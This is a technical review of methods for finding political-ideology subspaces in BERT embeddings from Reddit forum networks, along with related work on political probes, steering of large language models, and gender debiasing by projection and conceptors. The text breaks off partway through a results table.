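Each node in the network is a forum, and two forums are linked if they share disproportionately many users. The network grew from 108 forums and 324 links in 2013 to 412 forums and 2,536 links in 2019. For each year, Hofmann and colleagues trained a separate model and picked 1,000 words and two-word phrases that are more typical of political forums than of general ones, such as "abortion" and "social security". The method therefore requires knowing which forums are political, but not which side they are on.

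For each concept, the model starts with a matrix X. Each row is the average BERT vector of that concept in one forum, so X has 768 columns. The model first multiplies X by the matrix R, which should be close to a rotation:

X_r = XR

Two graph-convolution layers follow. Each one mixes a forum's vector with those of its neighbours:

H_new = σ(D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2) H W)

H holds the current vectors, starting with X_r. A is a table with a 1 for each pair of linked forums and a 0 for every other pair. Adding the identity matrix I links each forum to itself, so it keeps some of its own vector. D contains each forum's number of links, including the link to itself, and W is a matrix of learned weights. The function σ sets negative values to zero in the first layer and leaves all values unchanged in the second.

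Take two linked forums with one feature each, 1 and 3, and let W be 1. Each forum has two links, one to itself and one to the other. The weight of a link is 1 divided by the square root of the product of the two forums' link counts, here 1/√(2 × 2) = 1/2. The new values are:

first forum: ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

second forum: ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

The two forums now have identical vectors. In a larger network the smoothing is less complete, because each forum also has other neighbours. *Decoupling feature propagation from the design of graph auto-encoders* (2019) points out that the number of layers determines how many times features pass between neighbours, so with two layers a forum's vector also reflects the neighbours of its neighbours.

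The last step turns the final vectors z of two forums into the probability of a link:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z₁·z₂))

If both forums have the value 2, their dot product is 4 and p is 0.98. If one of them has −2 instead, p is 0.02. The second layer has to allow negative values, because otherwise the dot product could never be negative and p would never fall below 0.5.

Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced this combination of graph convolutions and a dot product, called a graph auto-encoder, together with a probabilistic version in *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*. They tested the approach on citation networks and found that adding node features significantly improved the predictions on several of them. The links a model already has are thus informative by themselves. Two forums with many neighbours in common will get similar vectors almost regardless of what their users write. Hofmann and colleagues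 compared their subspace with the full BERT embeddings, but not with random vectors in place of the text, so their link-prediction scores do not show how much the text contributes.

During training, the model works through the concepts one at a time, using the same R and W for all of them, and updates its weights after every ten. It trains on 60% of the concepts and 60% of the links, and the rest are for tuning and testing. Sharing R probably matters a great deal, because it makes training favour directions that work for many concepts. A quirk in how forums use "abortion" may match the links for that concept, but it will not help with "social security".

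### Why the two penalties need each other

The loss has three parts:

loss = prediction loss + λ_o × orthogonality penalty + λ_s × group penalty

The prediction loss is −log p for a pair of linked forums and −log(1 − p) for an unlinked pair, where p is the predicted probability of a link. When p is 0.98, the loss is 0.02 if the link exists and about 4 if it does not. The orthogonality penalty keeps R close to a rotation, and the group penalty removes coordinates by setting whole rows of the first layer's W to zero.

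Hofmann and colleagues do not discuss how the two penalties interact, but the formulas imply that neither would work alone. The graph model uses the embeddings only through the product XRW, so the rescaling that can make one coordinate cheaper also works on all 768 at once, with any constant k:

X(kR)(W/k) = XRW

The group penalty, however, falls to 1/k of its former value, so with k = 10 the model would cut it by 90% and still use all 768 coordinates. The orthogonality penalty prevents this. If R starts as an exact rotation, that penalty rises from 0 to 768 × (k² − 1)², which is about 7.5 million for k = 10.

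Without the group penalty, on the other hand, the model would have no reason to prefer one rotation to another. W can undo any further rotation Q:

X(RQ)(QᵀW) = XRW

Every rotation then gives the same predictions and an orthogonality penalty of zero. Only the group penalty favours a rotation that gathers the useful information on a few coordinates. R therefore cannot improve the predictions, even though it accounts for 589,824 of the model's 597,624 parameters.

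The balance between the penalties seems to have been fairly loose. Tuning selected the smallest orthogonality weight on offer, 0.001, in six of the seven years, and the smallest sparsity weight, 0.01, in five. With these two values, consider a coordinate whose row in W has length 1. Stretching the coordinate by a factor k and shortening its row to match costs:

0.001 × (k² − 1)² + 0.01/k

This is lowest when k is about 1.39, a stretch of 39%. For a row of length 0.1, the best stretch is about 9%. The model can therefore lower its loss by stretching the coordinates it relies on most, which would give them extra weight in any distance measured inside the subspace. Hofmann and colleagues do not report how close their final matrices were to true rotations.

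The size of the first layer raises another doubt. The layer has only ten outputs, so it can use at most ten directions from the embedding, however many rows of W are non-zero. A suitable rotation would confine these directions to ten axes or fewer, which would lower the group penalty without changing the predictions. Yet the subspaces for five of the seven years have between 13 and 19 dimensions. A 17-dimensional subspace, for example, must contain at least seven dimensions that have no effect on the predictions. Training evidently did not reach the most compact solution, so the method did not fully achieve its goal of a subspace with only ideological information.

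### SLAP4SLIP, which selects concepts

The method grew out of a model that selects words instead of dimensions. *Modeling Ideological Salience and Framing in Polarized Online Groups* (Hofmann, Dong and colleagues, 2022) introduced this model, SLAP4SLIP (Sparse Language Properties for Social Link Prediction). It uses the same Reddit network and looks for the smallest set of concepts that predicts the links well.

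A small example in the paper has eight forums in two separate groups. One concept is frequent in every forum of the first group and rare in every forum of the second, so its frequency predicts every link. Another concept's frequency varies just as much but does not follow the groups, so it predicts the links less well. Ranking concepts by variance, as principal component analysis ranks directions, could not distinguish the two concepts.

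SLAP4SLIP reduces each concept in each forum to a single number, which combines two measures:

- Salience is the concept's share of all mentions of political concepts in the forum.
- Framing is the cosine between the concept's average BERT vector and directions for five moral themes, such as loyalty versus betrayal.

The model learns how much weight to give each measure for each concept. It then feeds the 1,000 numbers per forum into a graph auto-encoder. A group penalty on the rows of the first weight matrix removes whole concepts, because here each row belongs to a concept. The moral directions come from a dictionary, with ten words for each end of each theme, so this version still depends on word lists. The later model doesn't need them because it takes the whole BERT vector as input.

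Hofmann, Dong and colleagues limited the model to 150 concepts and removed one component at a time. The table shows the mean AUC over the seven years.

| Version | Development links | Test links |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.906 | 0.912 |
| Salience only | 0.870 | 0.884 |
| Framing only | 0.869 | 0.890 |
| Linear layers instead of graph convolutions | 0.760 | 0.749 |
| No sparsity, all 1,000 concepts | 0.913 | 0.873 |

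Replacing the graph convolutions reduced performance by far the most. The paper attributes their benefit to smoothing, since a forum that never mentions a concept can borrow a value from its neighbours. That is plausible, but the linear version also differs in two other ways. It has no access to the known links, so part of the gap may reflect how well known links predict missing ones. It also needs more concepts, so the limit of 150 put it at a disadvantage. In 2016 its performance began to drop with fewer than about 400 concepts, whereas the graph versions did as well with 200. Its score of 0.749 still shows that text without the network predicts links much better than chance.

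The evidence that sparsity improves the predictions is weaker. The sparse model did better by 0.039 on the test links but slightly worse on the development links. It is safer to conclude that most concepts can be removed without making the predictions much worse.

For about 80% of the selected concepts, the model used salience alone. "Fascist", for example, is frequent in communist forums, whose users see fascism as the main opposing ideology. Among the rest, "mainstream" stood out because users of right-wing forums tend to describe mainstream media in terms of degradation. SLAP4SLIP thus depends mostly on what forum users talk about, which may reflect topic as much as ideology. The later model does not take word frequencies as input, although topic can still affect its vectors through the surrounding words.

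To check the selected concepts against evidence from outside Reddit, Hofmann, Dong and colleagues used DW-NOMINATE scores, which place members of the US Congress on a left–right scale by their votes. They took 28 forums about state politics in 2018 and gave each the average score of the House members its state elected that November. The averages ran from −0.399 for Massachusetts to 0.467 for Idaho. They then compared the five most frequent salience-based concepts the model had selected with other concepts of similar frequency.

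The frequencies of the selected concepts had a mean absolute correlation of 0.285 with the scores, compared with 0.126 for the rejected concepts. With 28 states, unrelated numbers would give about 0.15, so the rejected concepts did no better than chance. Classifiers that used the selected concepts to separate the more liberal half of the states from the more conservative half were 65.7% accurate on average, while classifiers that used the rejected concepts were 49.1% accurate.

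This is encouraging because the model used no votes or party labels, but the test is small. Both differences were statistically significant, but the accuracy difference was tested on 100 random splits of the same 28 forums, and those splits are not independent. An accuracy of 66% leaves much of the difference between states unexplained.

### Conditions for using a network

Linked nodes in the network must tend to be similar in the trait under study (homophily). The Reddit networks have a modularity between 0.56 and 0.67, well above the usual threshold of 0.3 for a polarised network. Modularity compares the number of links inside clusters with the number expected by chance, so a high value shows that forums cluster, but not why.

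Forums can share users because of a common interest or country as well as a common ideology. In *GASTON*, Wloch, Hebert and colleagues (2026) trained vectors for 6,132 Reddit communities on their users and posts. In a two-dimensional plot of a sample, the forums for Democrats and Republicans appeared close together, and Canadian forums formed their own cluster. Hofmann and colleagues restricted their network to political forums, which removes the broadest differences in topic, but forums about guns or a single state may still attract the same people for reasons other than ideology. A subspace that predicts the links between forums would also reflect those reasons.

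The evidence for homophily on Twitter is better. *A political cartography of news sharing* (2025) estimates users' politics from which of 433 members of parliament they followed. It cites earlier French research in which such estimates agreed closely with how users described themselves. That agreement connects whom users follow to the text they write.

Each node also needs enough text to give a stable average for each concept. Forums usually have enough, but a single Twitter user may rarely mention social security. Hofmann and colleagues suggest grouping users into clusters first.

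Finally, the links must not come from conflict. People sometimes post in a forum to argue with its members, so two hostile forums can share many users. The model cannot represent hostile links. Graph convolutions make linked forums more alike, and the dot product gives high probabilities to similar vectors, so these links would train the model to ignore the differences it should find. Hofmann and colleagues report that conflict did not affect their results, but warn that it could if homophily is too low.

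Using a different kind of link may reduce the problem. *Relationship between ideology and language in the Catalan independence context* (2026) uses retweets instead of follows, quotes or replies, on the grounds that a retweet implies agreement. Some retweets don't, and *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) explicitly counts retweets of antagonising posts from the opposing camp. In some data, the kind of link makes little difference. *In-Group Love, Out-Group Hate* (2024) estimated ideology from retweets for about 40,000 users and found a correlation of 0.89 with estimates based on followers. The choice of influential accounts, whose retweeters the method compares, can matter more. *Sampled Datasets Risk Substantial Bias in the Identification of Political Polarization* (2024) warns that this choice significantly affects the estimates.

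Hofmann and colleagues suggest using friendship networks to study gender bias and citation networks to study differences between scientific fields, but they tested neither. Friendship links would have to reflect gender more strongly than age, school or neighbourhood, so gender bias seems a harder case than political forums.

### Networks and embeddings since 2022

Few researchers seem to have used a social network to find a subspace in existing embeddings without changing the embeddings themselves. Most methods that combine networks with language models change the embeddings or build new ones.

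Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024), in *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*, retrained a sentence version of BERT on 197,306 votes from a debating website. Training moved the vectors of two statements closer together if the same users tended to support both. The first principal component then separated Democrats from Republicans, which it had not done before. Accuracy at telling related beliefs from opposed ones rose from 0.376 to 0.674 on held-out data. But the correlation with human judgements of sentence similarity fell from 0.877 to 0.718, so the model became somewhat worse at representing meaning in general. Because training changed the whole space, the result cannot be used to determine how much ideology the original vectors contained, or where.

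Wloch and colleagues also trained new vectors, to detect harmful posts. Their system scored 0.971 (F1) at detecting posts that break a forum's rules, compared with 0.696 for BERT on the text alone. When they started each community's vector from its average text instead of its users, the score fell to 0.754. They conclude that who takes part in a community is more informative than what its members write. However, an older system that also starts from average text scored 0.961, so the users cannot fully explain the result.

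Other methods feed the network into the language model. *ConGraT* (2023) describes two, SocialBERT and LMSOC, that give BERT a vector for a node's position in the network as if the vector were an extra word. *Reading Between the Tweets* (2024) trains a separate GPT-2 for each Twitter community and lets each model learn from the communities that its own community retweets.

*Unsupervised Belief Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Variational Graph Auto-Encoders* (2021) introduced InfoVGAE, which is a closer match because it also finds ideological axes without labels. It places users and posts in a space where no coordinate can be negative. As *Unsupervised Image Classification by Ideological Affiliation from User-Content Interaction Patterns* (2023) explains, vectors in such a space can be at right angles only if they lie along different axes, so opposing camps tend to get an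 axis each. This serves the same purpose as the rotation R in Hofmann and colleagues' model. When grouping members of Congress from their voting records, InfoVGAE reduced errors by 17.4%. But it builds its space from who interacted with what, so its axes are not directions in a language model. *Interpretable belief representation learning on social networks* (Li, 2025) extended InfoVGAE with guidance from language models for sparse and noisy networks.

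*Distilling Semantic Concept Embeddings from Contrastively Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2023) uses the most similar technique, though it doesn't involve social networks. It leaves BERT's vectors for words in sentences unchanged and learns a matrix that projects them into a smaller space where chosen pairs are similar. Pairs of linked forums could probably serve as the training examples.

Recent research on ideology in larger models mostly relies on labels or word lists. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) uses the party labels on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B. This direction separates the parties with an AUC of 0.945, compared with 0.715 for the difference between the party averages. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) also finds linear representations of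 liberal and conservative views. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang) trains probes on DW-NOMINATE scores, which SLAP4SLIP had used only as an outside check. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from opposing left- and right-wing statements, and *Persona Perspectives* (2026) still builds each of its axes from ten pairs of words.

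Labels are the easier option for American party politics, where every member of Congress has a known party and a voting record. A network is more useful where nobody has labelled the text or where there are more than two camps. It can also supply labels for training a classifier. *In-Group Love, Out-Group Hate* turned the retweet-based scores of about 94,000 users into training data for Llama 3.1 8B, which then classified all 8.7 million users in the dataset from their tweets. This method uses homophily to supervise a much larger model, but it does not isolate a subspace.

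## What the method found in political discussion on Reddit

Hofmann and colleagues took the comments for their experiment from the Reddit Politosphere, a collection they had built. It goes back to 2008, but they left out the years before 2013 to keep training stable, because the networks for those years had fewer than 100 forums.

They set aside 200 of each year's 1,000 concepts for tuning the settings and 200 for the final test, and split the links in the same proportions. The score is the mean AUC for the held-out links over the 200 test concepts, so a subspace does well only if it works for words that were not used to find it. For comparison, they trained the graph model on the full BERT vectors, without the rotation or the sparsity penalty.

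| Year | Comments (millions) | Forums | Links | Dimensions kept | AUC, subspace | AUC, full vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 6.3 | 108 | 324 | 17 | 0.699 | 0.683 |
| 2014 | 6.7 | 132 | 335 | 17 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 2015 | 9.2 | 168 | 493 | 17 | 0.660 | 0.699 |
| 2016 | 34.8 | 255 | 1,318 | 13 | 0.669 | 0.683 |
| 2017 | 38.3 | 295 | 1,572 | 6 | 0.687 | 0.687 |
| 2018 | 40.2 | 316 | 1,604 | 19 | 0.695 | 0.700 |
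| 2019 | 46.6 | 412 | 2,536 | 6 | 0.696 | 0.707 |
| Mean | | | | | 0.692 | 0.698 |

Random guessing would score 0.5, so the subspaces kept about 97% of the full vectors' advantage over chance with at most 2.5% of the dimensions. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that most of the information in BERT's vectors is unrelated to framing, the way speakers stress some aspects of an issue over others.

The comparison is too weak to show that the discarded dimensions were uninformative. The graph model can use at most ten directions, even from the full vectors, so the full-vector score measures how well ten freely chosen directions predict the links. The whole vector might predict them much better. The near-tie is good evidence that the two penalties did little harm, but Hofmann and colleagues don't report training the same graph model on the complement, which they would need to do to show that it was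 uninformative.

An AUC of 0.69 is also modest. At that level, the model ranks a linked pair of forums above an unlinked pair about 69% of the time. The score is modest partly because each prediction uses a single concept. SLAP4SLIP, the earlier model that selects words, combined up to 150 concepts and reached 0.912. Hofmann and colleagues did not combine concepts in the newer model, so it is unclear how much doing so would improve the subspace's predictions.

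The method's performance depended a good deal on its settings. On the 2014 data, the 27 combinations tested averaged 0.599 on the tuning links, and the best reached 0.717. The search took 11 to 13 hours per year of data on one graphics card, compared with about an hour for the three settings of the simpler model. Anyone applying the method to a new network will probably need to repeat this search.

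### Antonym pairs

The method uses no labels, so its dimensions have no names. To interpret them, Hofmann and colleagues first looked at pairs of antonyms from an existing collection. They kept a pair only if both words occurred at least 100 times in every year and each was the other's nearest neighbour. The second condition removes odd pairs such as "conventional" and "nuclear" and keeps ones such as "conventional" and "unconventional". After this filtering, 972 pairs remained.

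For each year, they averaged each word's BERT vectors over all forums and projected the averages into the subspace. If p* and q* are the projections of the two words, the pair's score is the sum of their lengths:

s = ‖p*‖ + ‖q*‖

They took a high score to mean that the subspace captures much of the pair's meaning. The table shows some of the highest- and lowest-scoring pairs.

| Type | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
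|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | autocratic/democratic, biased/impartial, immoral/moral | first/second, former/latter, north/south |
| Nouns | patriot/traitor, barbarism/culture, guilt/innocence | afternoon/morning, husband/wife, king/queen |
| Verbs | criminalize/decriminalize, dehumanize/humanize, deport/repatriate | lock/unlock, forget/remember, guess/know |

They then compared the top 100 pairs with the bottom 100, using published word ratings from volunteers. The top pairs were less concrete in every year, with an average rating of 0.290 compared with 0.414. They were also more closely related to morality in every year, but the difference was much smaller (0.122 compared with 0.104). Ratings of emotion showed no clear trend. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the subspace encodes abstract, evaluative meaning.

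The lists mostly fit this description, with some exceptions. "Plummet" and "skyrocket" are among the top four verb pairs in four of the seven years, and "decrypt" and "encrypt" appear in 2015. These pairs look more like topics (prices and computer security) than evaluations. "Hate" and "love", which are clearly evaluative, are among the bottom four verb pairs in 2013 and 2017. "Agree" and "disagree" are near the top in 2015 and near the bottom in 2019.

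The score does not measure whether the subspace separates the two words in a pair. In a two-dimensional subspace, two words that both project to (3, 0) score 6, although their projections are identical. Two words at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) score only 2, although they point in opposite directions. The length of p* − q* would be a more direct measure. Hofmann and colleagues say that other formulas gave similar results, but they do not show those results. The top pairs also tend to be rarer and more formal than the bottom ones, and the study reports no control for word frequency. The antonyms therefore suggest which words have large components in the subspace, but they are weaker evidence of which distinctions it makes.

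### Left, right and Trump

In a second approach, Hofmann and colleagues checked whether known political camps separate in the subspace. They picked a left-wing forum, socialism, and a right-wing one, conservatives, both among the largest. For each year, they trained a logistic regression classifier to predict which forum a concept's vector came from. The table shows the accuracy on test vectors, where guessing would give 0.5.

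| Year | Subspace | Full vectors | Complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.946 | 0.887 | 0.700 |
| 2014 | 0.954 | 0.842 | 0.750 |
| 2015 | 0.925 | 0.850 | 0.754 |
| 2016 | 0.904 | 0.792 | 0.717 |
| 2017 | 0.783 | 0.779 | 0.746 |
| 2018 | 0.625 | 0.817 | 0.775 |
| 2019 | 0.621 | 0.838 | 0.842 |
| Mean | 0.823 | 0.829 | 0.755 |

Until 2016, the 13 to 17 dimensions of the subspace gave better predictions than all 768 dimensions of the full vectors. The full vectors contain all the information in the subspace, but a classifier with 768 inputs and a limited number of examples easily learns coincidental patterns, and using fewer inputs reduces that risk. These results are the study's best evidence that the method gathered political differences into a few dimensions, because the method never used the forums' political leanings.

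The accuracies may still be somewhat too high. Each one matches a whole number of correct predictions out of 240, which is a fifth of the 1,200 vectors that 600 training concepts would give in two forums. If Hofmann and colleagues used the training concepts, the method learned the subspace from data that included the test vectors.

After 2016, accuracy fell sharply in the subspace, but held up in the full vectors and rose in the complement. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the drop to Donald Trump, who they argue is hard to place on the left–right spectrum. They also argue that the main divide in Reddit's political forums changed from left against right to supporters against opponents of Trump. If so, left–right differences would no longer help to predict which forums share users, and the method would leave them out of the subspace. Hofmann and colleagues support this explanation with a plot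 of vectors from a pro-Trump forum (The_Donald) and an anti-Trump one (AntiTrumpAlliance), which separated in the subspace after 2016. Other choices of forum gave similar results for both divides.

Two simpler explanations fit less well. The later subspaces may have been too small to hold the left–right divide, as those for 2017 and 2019 had only six dimensions. But the 2018 subspace was the largest of all, with 19, and accuracy was only 0.625. Differences between the two forums may also have mattered less to the overall predictions as the network grew. But the number of forums rose by half from 2015 to 2016, when accuracy barely changed, and by only 7% from 2017 to 2018, when it dropped the most.

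The Trump explanation is thus plausible, but the evidence for it is all plots. Hofmann and colleagues report no classifier accuracy for the two Trump forums. A stronger test would be to train the same classifiers on those forums and check whether accuracy in the subspace rises as left–right accuracy falls.

### Does the subspace hold "all and only" ideology?

Hofmann and colleagues intended the subspace to hold "all and only" the information relevant to ideological framing, which would leave none in the complement. But a classifier using the complement could tell the left-wing forum from the right-wing one in every year, with an accuracy of at least 0.700.

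The 2019 result is the clearest. The complement, with an accuracy of 0.842, did much better than the subspace and as well as the full vectors, whose accuracy of 0.838 differs by only one vector if there were 240. Comparing the complement with the full vectors is a small test of removing the subspace. Removal lowered accuracy by 0.187 in 2013 but made no difference in 2019, when the information that separates the two forums was almost entirely outside the subspace.

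The 2019 subspace may omit the left-right divide because the Trump divide had replaced it by then. That would justify using the method to find whatever divide currently shapes the network, but it would not justify the definition, because socialism and conservatism are ideologies in any year. A researcher who deleted the 2019 subspace to remove political bias would have left the left-right bias in place.

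A better defence is that the classifier may not be detecting ideology. With only one forum on each side, it could rely on a forum's usual topics, its slang or the nationality of its users, and so be accurate in the complement for reasons unrelated to politics. But the same objection applies to the score of 0.946 in the subspace in 2013. Repeating the test with other pairs of forums would not remove the problem, because each pair has it too. Researchers could instead train the classifier on several left- and right-wing forums and test it on forums left out of the training data.

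The "only" half of the claim has less direct evidence. Hofmann and colleagues did not train a probe to look for grammar or topic inside the subspace. The larger subspaces also contain some dimensions that do not affect the graph model's predictions.

The study compares the learned subspace only with the full vectors, not with a random subspace of equal size or the leading principal components. The missing baselines matter for both main results. A random 17-dimensional subspace might also score well above 0.5, because the known links are informative by themselves. Principal components would be a stronger baseline for telling the two forums apart. The plots show no clear clusters along the first two components of the full vectors, but the first 17 might separate the forums well. Without these baselines, one can conclude that the learned subspace is sufficient for the graph model's predictions,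 but not that finding it required a social network.

Hofmann and colleagues also did not remove the subspace from BERT to test whether debiasing made its predictions more neutral or hurt its performance on language tasks. The study therefore cannot support using the method to make software fairer.

### Concepts that divide the forums

In the last analysis, Hofmann and colleagues used the subspace to rank concepts by how much they divide the forums. For each concept in the 2016 data, they calculated the average distance within the subspace between its forum vectors and their common centre. Concepts with a larger spread gave better link predictions. Spread explained 34% of the variation in AUC across 600 concepts, a correlation of about 0.59.

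"Abortion" and "lgbt" predictably scored high on both measures. So did "protesters" and "social security", which researchers of polarisation have studied less. The vectors for "lgbt" formed a long ellipse with left-wing forums at one end and right-wing forums at the other, while those for "private server" formed a tight cluster.

This could be a useful way to find divisive issues without deciding on them in advance, but it is partly circular as evidence about the subspace. The 600 concepts are probably the ones used for training, and the model can hardly predict links from a concept whose vectors are nearly the same in every forum. Some correlation would therefore be likely in any subspace the model had learned to use. The same correlation for the full vectors or the complement would show whether the subspace adds anything, but Hofmann and colleagues do not report it.

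### Political directions in newer models

Most studies from 2025 and 2026 look for political directions in models with billions of parameters, and start from labels. Kim and colleagues used the DW-NOMINATE scores of 552 US politicians as labels. They prompted seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna to write a statement as each politician, and trained a linear probe on each attention head to predict the scores.

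Linear probes on the best attention heads predicted the scores of politicians left out of training with rank correlations of about 0.85, and non-linear probes did about as well. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15. The Reddit study lacks this kind of baseline. Without further training, the probes also predicted the political slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80.

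The two studies measure slightly different things. Kim and colleagues' prompts contained little besides a name, so their probes detect information the model encodes about a person's politics. This approach needs public figures with voting records. Hofmann and colleagues' vectors reflect how people use words such as "immigrants", and their approach needs millions of comments and a record of who posted where.

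The newer studies also test whether the directions affect what a model writes. Kim and colleagues pushed the models' activations along the probe directions while the models wrote about nine issues. GPT-4o, whose ratings of a sample had closely matched those of ten people, then rated the slant of 1,134 texts. The correlation between the strength of the push and the slant was 0.607 for Llama 2 and just under 0.4 for the other two models. The effect was most reliable for immigration and abortion. Very strong pushes made the text incoherent. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simple method of this kind also works in several languages.

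Tam did the same with a direction learned from the tweets of members of Congress. When Tam pushed Llama 3.1 8B to the left, it completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for equal access to care. When Tam pushed it to the right, it produced "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed a made-up quotation to a real Republican congressman. The model gave much the same answers either way when asked which car to buy or which energy source is best for a home. Tam used 150 prompts but reports only examples of the results, so it is hard to say how often the method works.

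Removing Tam's direction did not reliably make the model neutral. The description of Bernie Sanders became purely factual, but that of Medicare for All became "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy more than one dimension, that the model may have a general lean, or that later layers may restore the signal. Tam also cites, as evidence for several dimensions, that the probe separates the parties much better than the difference between their averages does. But the probe also uses a single direction, so this result shows only that the difference between the averages is a poor choice of direction.

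Zhang found other signs that one direction is not enough. Using Kim and colleagues' method, Zhang steered three models and had them label 240 political statements as liberal or conservative. When steered to the right, Llama 2 labelled more statements liberal, as if its own position had moved. Llama 3.1 mostly did the opposite. The correlations between steering strength and the average label were often above 0.9 in absolute value, but each uses only seven strengths, so they show a consistent trend rather than a large effect.

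Steering had much less influence on simulated votes. Models told to answer as a liberal chose Joe Biden over Donald Trump almost regardless of how they were steered. When Llama 2 was told to answer as a conservative, steering it to the right made it choose Biden more often. Zhang concludes that models encode ideology in several partly separate structures, but also raises the possibility that safety training makes models resist steering on elections.

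*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* tries to separate these structures. Its labels come from GPT-4o, which wrote left- and right-wing statements about 970 news headlines along four dimensions: economic, diplomatic, civil and social. In Llama 3 8B, the directions for economic equality (left) and civil authority (right) had a correlation of 0.85 in layer 8 and −0.17 in layer 28. The paper attributes the separation to its method, but the same method produced both correlations, so the difference must come from the layers.

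*Persona Perspectives* (November 2026) shows that separation can depend on the prompt as well as the layer. It measured where 9,493 common words lie along a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis in Llama 3.1 8B. With no instruction, the two positions were uncorrelated (r = 0.02). Words towards the liberal end also tended to be towards the good end when the prompt told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat (r = 0.75), as did words towards the conservative end when it told the model to respond as a conservative Republican (r = 0.79).

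These changes affected the model's answers. Pushing the model along one axis also shifted its judgements on others, and the angles between the axes under a given persona predicted those shifts better than the angles under the opposite persona. The changes also distorted the results of three fixed probes, trained without a persona, that estimated the probability that conservative positions on controversial moral questions were acceptable. Their median estimates were 3–21% under the liberal persona and 67–97% under the conservative one. A political direction that looks separate from moral judgement under a neutral prompt may therefore overlap with it when the prompt gives the model a point of view, so researchers need to repeat the test under each kind of prompt they expect in use.

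## Removing a subspace and what it costs

A direction that carries political or gender information usually carries other information too, so deleting it can damage abilities unrelated to the bias. Researchers have studied this damage mainly for gender, often by having a classifier predict people's professions from their biographies. Their removal methods range from deleting a single direction to preventing any classifier from detecting a concept.

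### One projection

The 2016 procedure subtracts the leading principal component of the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she". *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) examined its effect on GloVe, word2vec and FastText vectors. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variance in the differences, the first five for nearly 80%, and the first ten for more than 93%.

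Removing the first component brought direct bias, the average projection of neutral words on the gender direction, to nearly zero in all three sets of vectors. Removing more components made almost no further difference. The association measured by WEAT fell more slowly and unevenly, and removing any single component alone hardly changed it. The vectors moved further from their original positions with each component removed, and words tended to keep fewer of their nearest neighbours. Kresin and colleagues plot these measures on a normalised scale, so the graphs show the direction of the changes but not their size.

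Two of these results were almost inevitable, because the first component is nearly the same as the direction used to measure direct bias, and the distance a vector moves is the length of the part removed, which cannot shrink as the researcher removes more components. The WEAT result is more informative because it suggests that much of the association lies outside the leading components. This is consistent with the gender clusters that Gonen and Goldberg found after debiasing.

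### Repeated projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) uses classifiers to find the directions instead. Its method, Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. The classifier's score depends only on a vector's position along one direction, so INLP projects that direction out.

The classifier can no longer predict gender from the altered vectors, but a new one may. INLP therefore trains another classifier, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than guessing. Each direction removed is at right angles to the earlier ones.

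Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, using the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions taken from Bolukbasi and colleagues' word pairs. The ten learned directions therefore captured much more of the gender information than the ten from hand-picked pairs.

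The overlap between k-means clusters and gender also fell from 100% to 0.31%. But most of the professions' biased neighbours remained, and the correlation between a profession's original bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. The vectors remained useful, and their agreement with human judgements of word similarity even rose from 0.373 to 0.489 on one standard test.

The loss of accuracy was clearer in BERT. Ravfogel and colleagues used Bias in Bios, a dataset of 393,423 web biographies, to predict which of 28 professions each person had. They trained 300 gender classifiers in succession, which can remove up to 300 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The typical gap between men and women in how often their profession was predicted correctly fell from 0.184 to 0.095.

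The loss of accuracy also depends on how closely the task is associated with the attribute. In another experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues removed race from vectors used to classify tweets as happy or sad. When half of the tweets in each class were in African American English, accuracy fell only from 0.76 to 0.75. When the share was 80% for happy tweets and 20% for sad ones, it fell from 0.84 to 0.67. Part of that drop is probably because the classifier could no longer use race to guess the sentiment.

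### Soft projection with conceptors

INLP deletes each direction completely. A conceptor shrinks directions by different amounts, according to how strongly the vectors of gendered words extend along them. If these vectors are x₁ to xₙ, the conceptor is the matrix C that minimises:

(mean of ‖x − Cx‖²) + α⁻² × ‖C‖²_F

The first term rewards C for reproducing the gendered words, and the second penalises large entries. The solution is:

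C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹, where R = (x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ) / n

Multiplying an embedding by I − C then shrinks the gendered directions. If the vectors have a mean of zero and a variance of s along an eigenvector of R, that direction keeps this fraction of its length:

1 / (1 + α²s)

When α = 1, a direction with a variance of 4 keeps one fifth of its length, and a direction with a variance of 0.25 keeps four fifths. Raising α to 2 would leave 1/17 of the first direction's length, and lowering α to 0.5 would leave half.

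Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc (2022), in *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models*, applied this method to BERT and GPT models with α = 1, but their pseudocode omits the division by n. With 1,000 word vectors, a direction with a variance of 4 would then keep only 1/4,001 of its length, so the removal may have been less soft than the formula suggests. They built separate conceptors from common gendered words, rarer ones and names, and merged them with an operation that acts like a logical OR. Merging the conceptors worked more reliably than putting all the words in one list.

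One version applies the conceptor to the model's finished embeddings. The other, conceptor-intervened BERT (CI-BERT), puts a conceptor after every layer and continues training the model. The table shows the average absolute effect size on six SEAT tests for gender and the average GLUE score.

| Model | Method | SEAT | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
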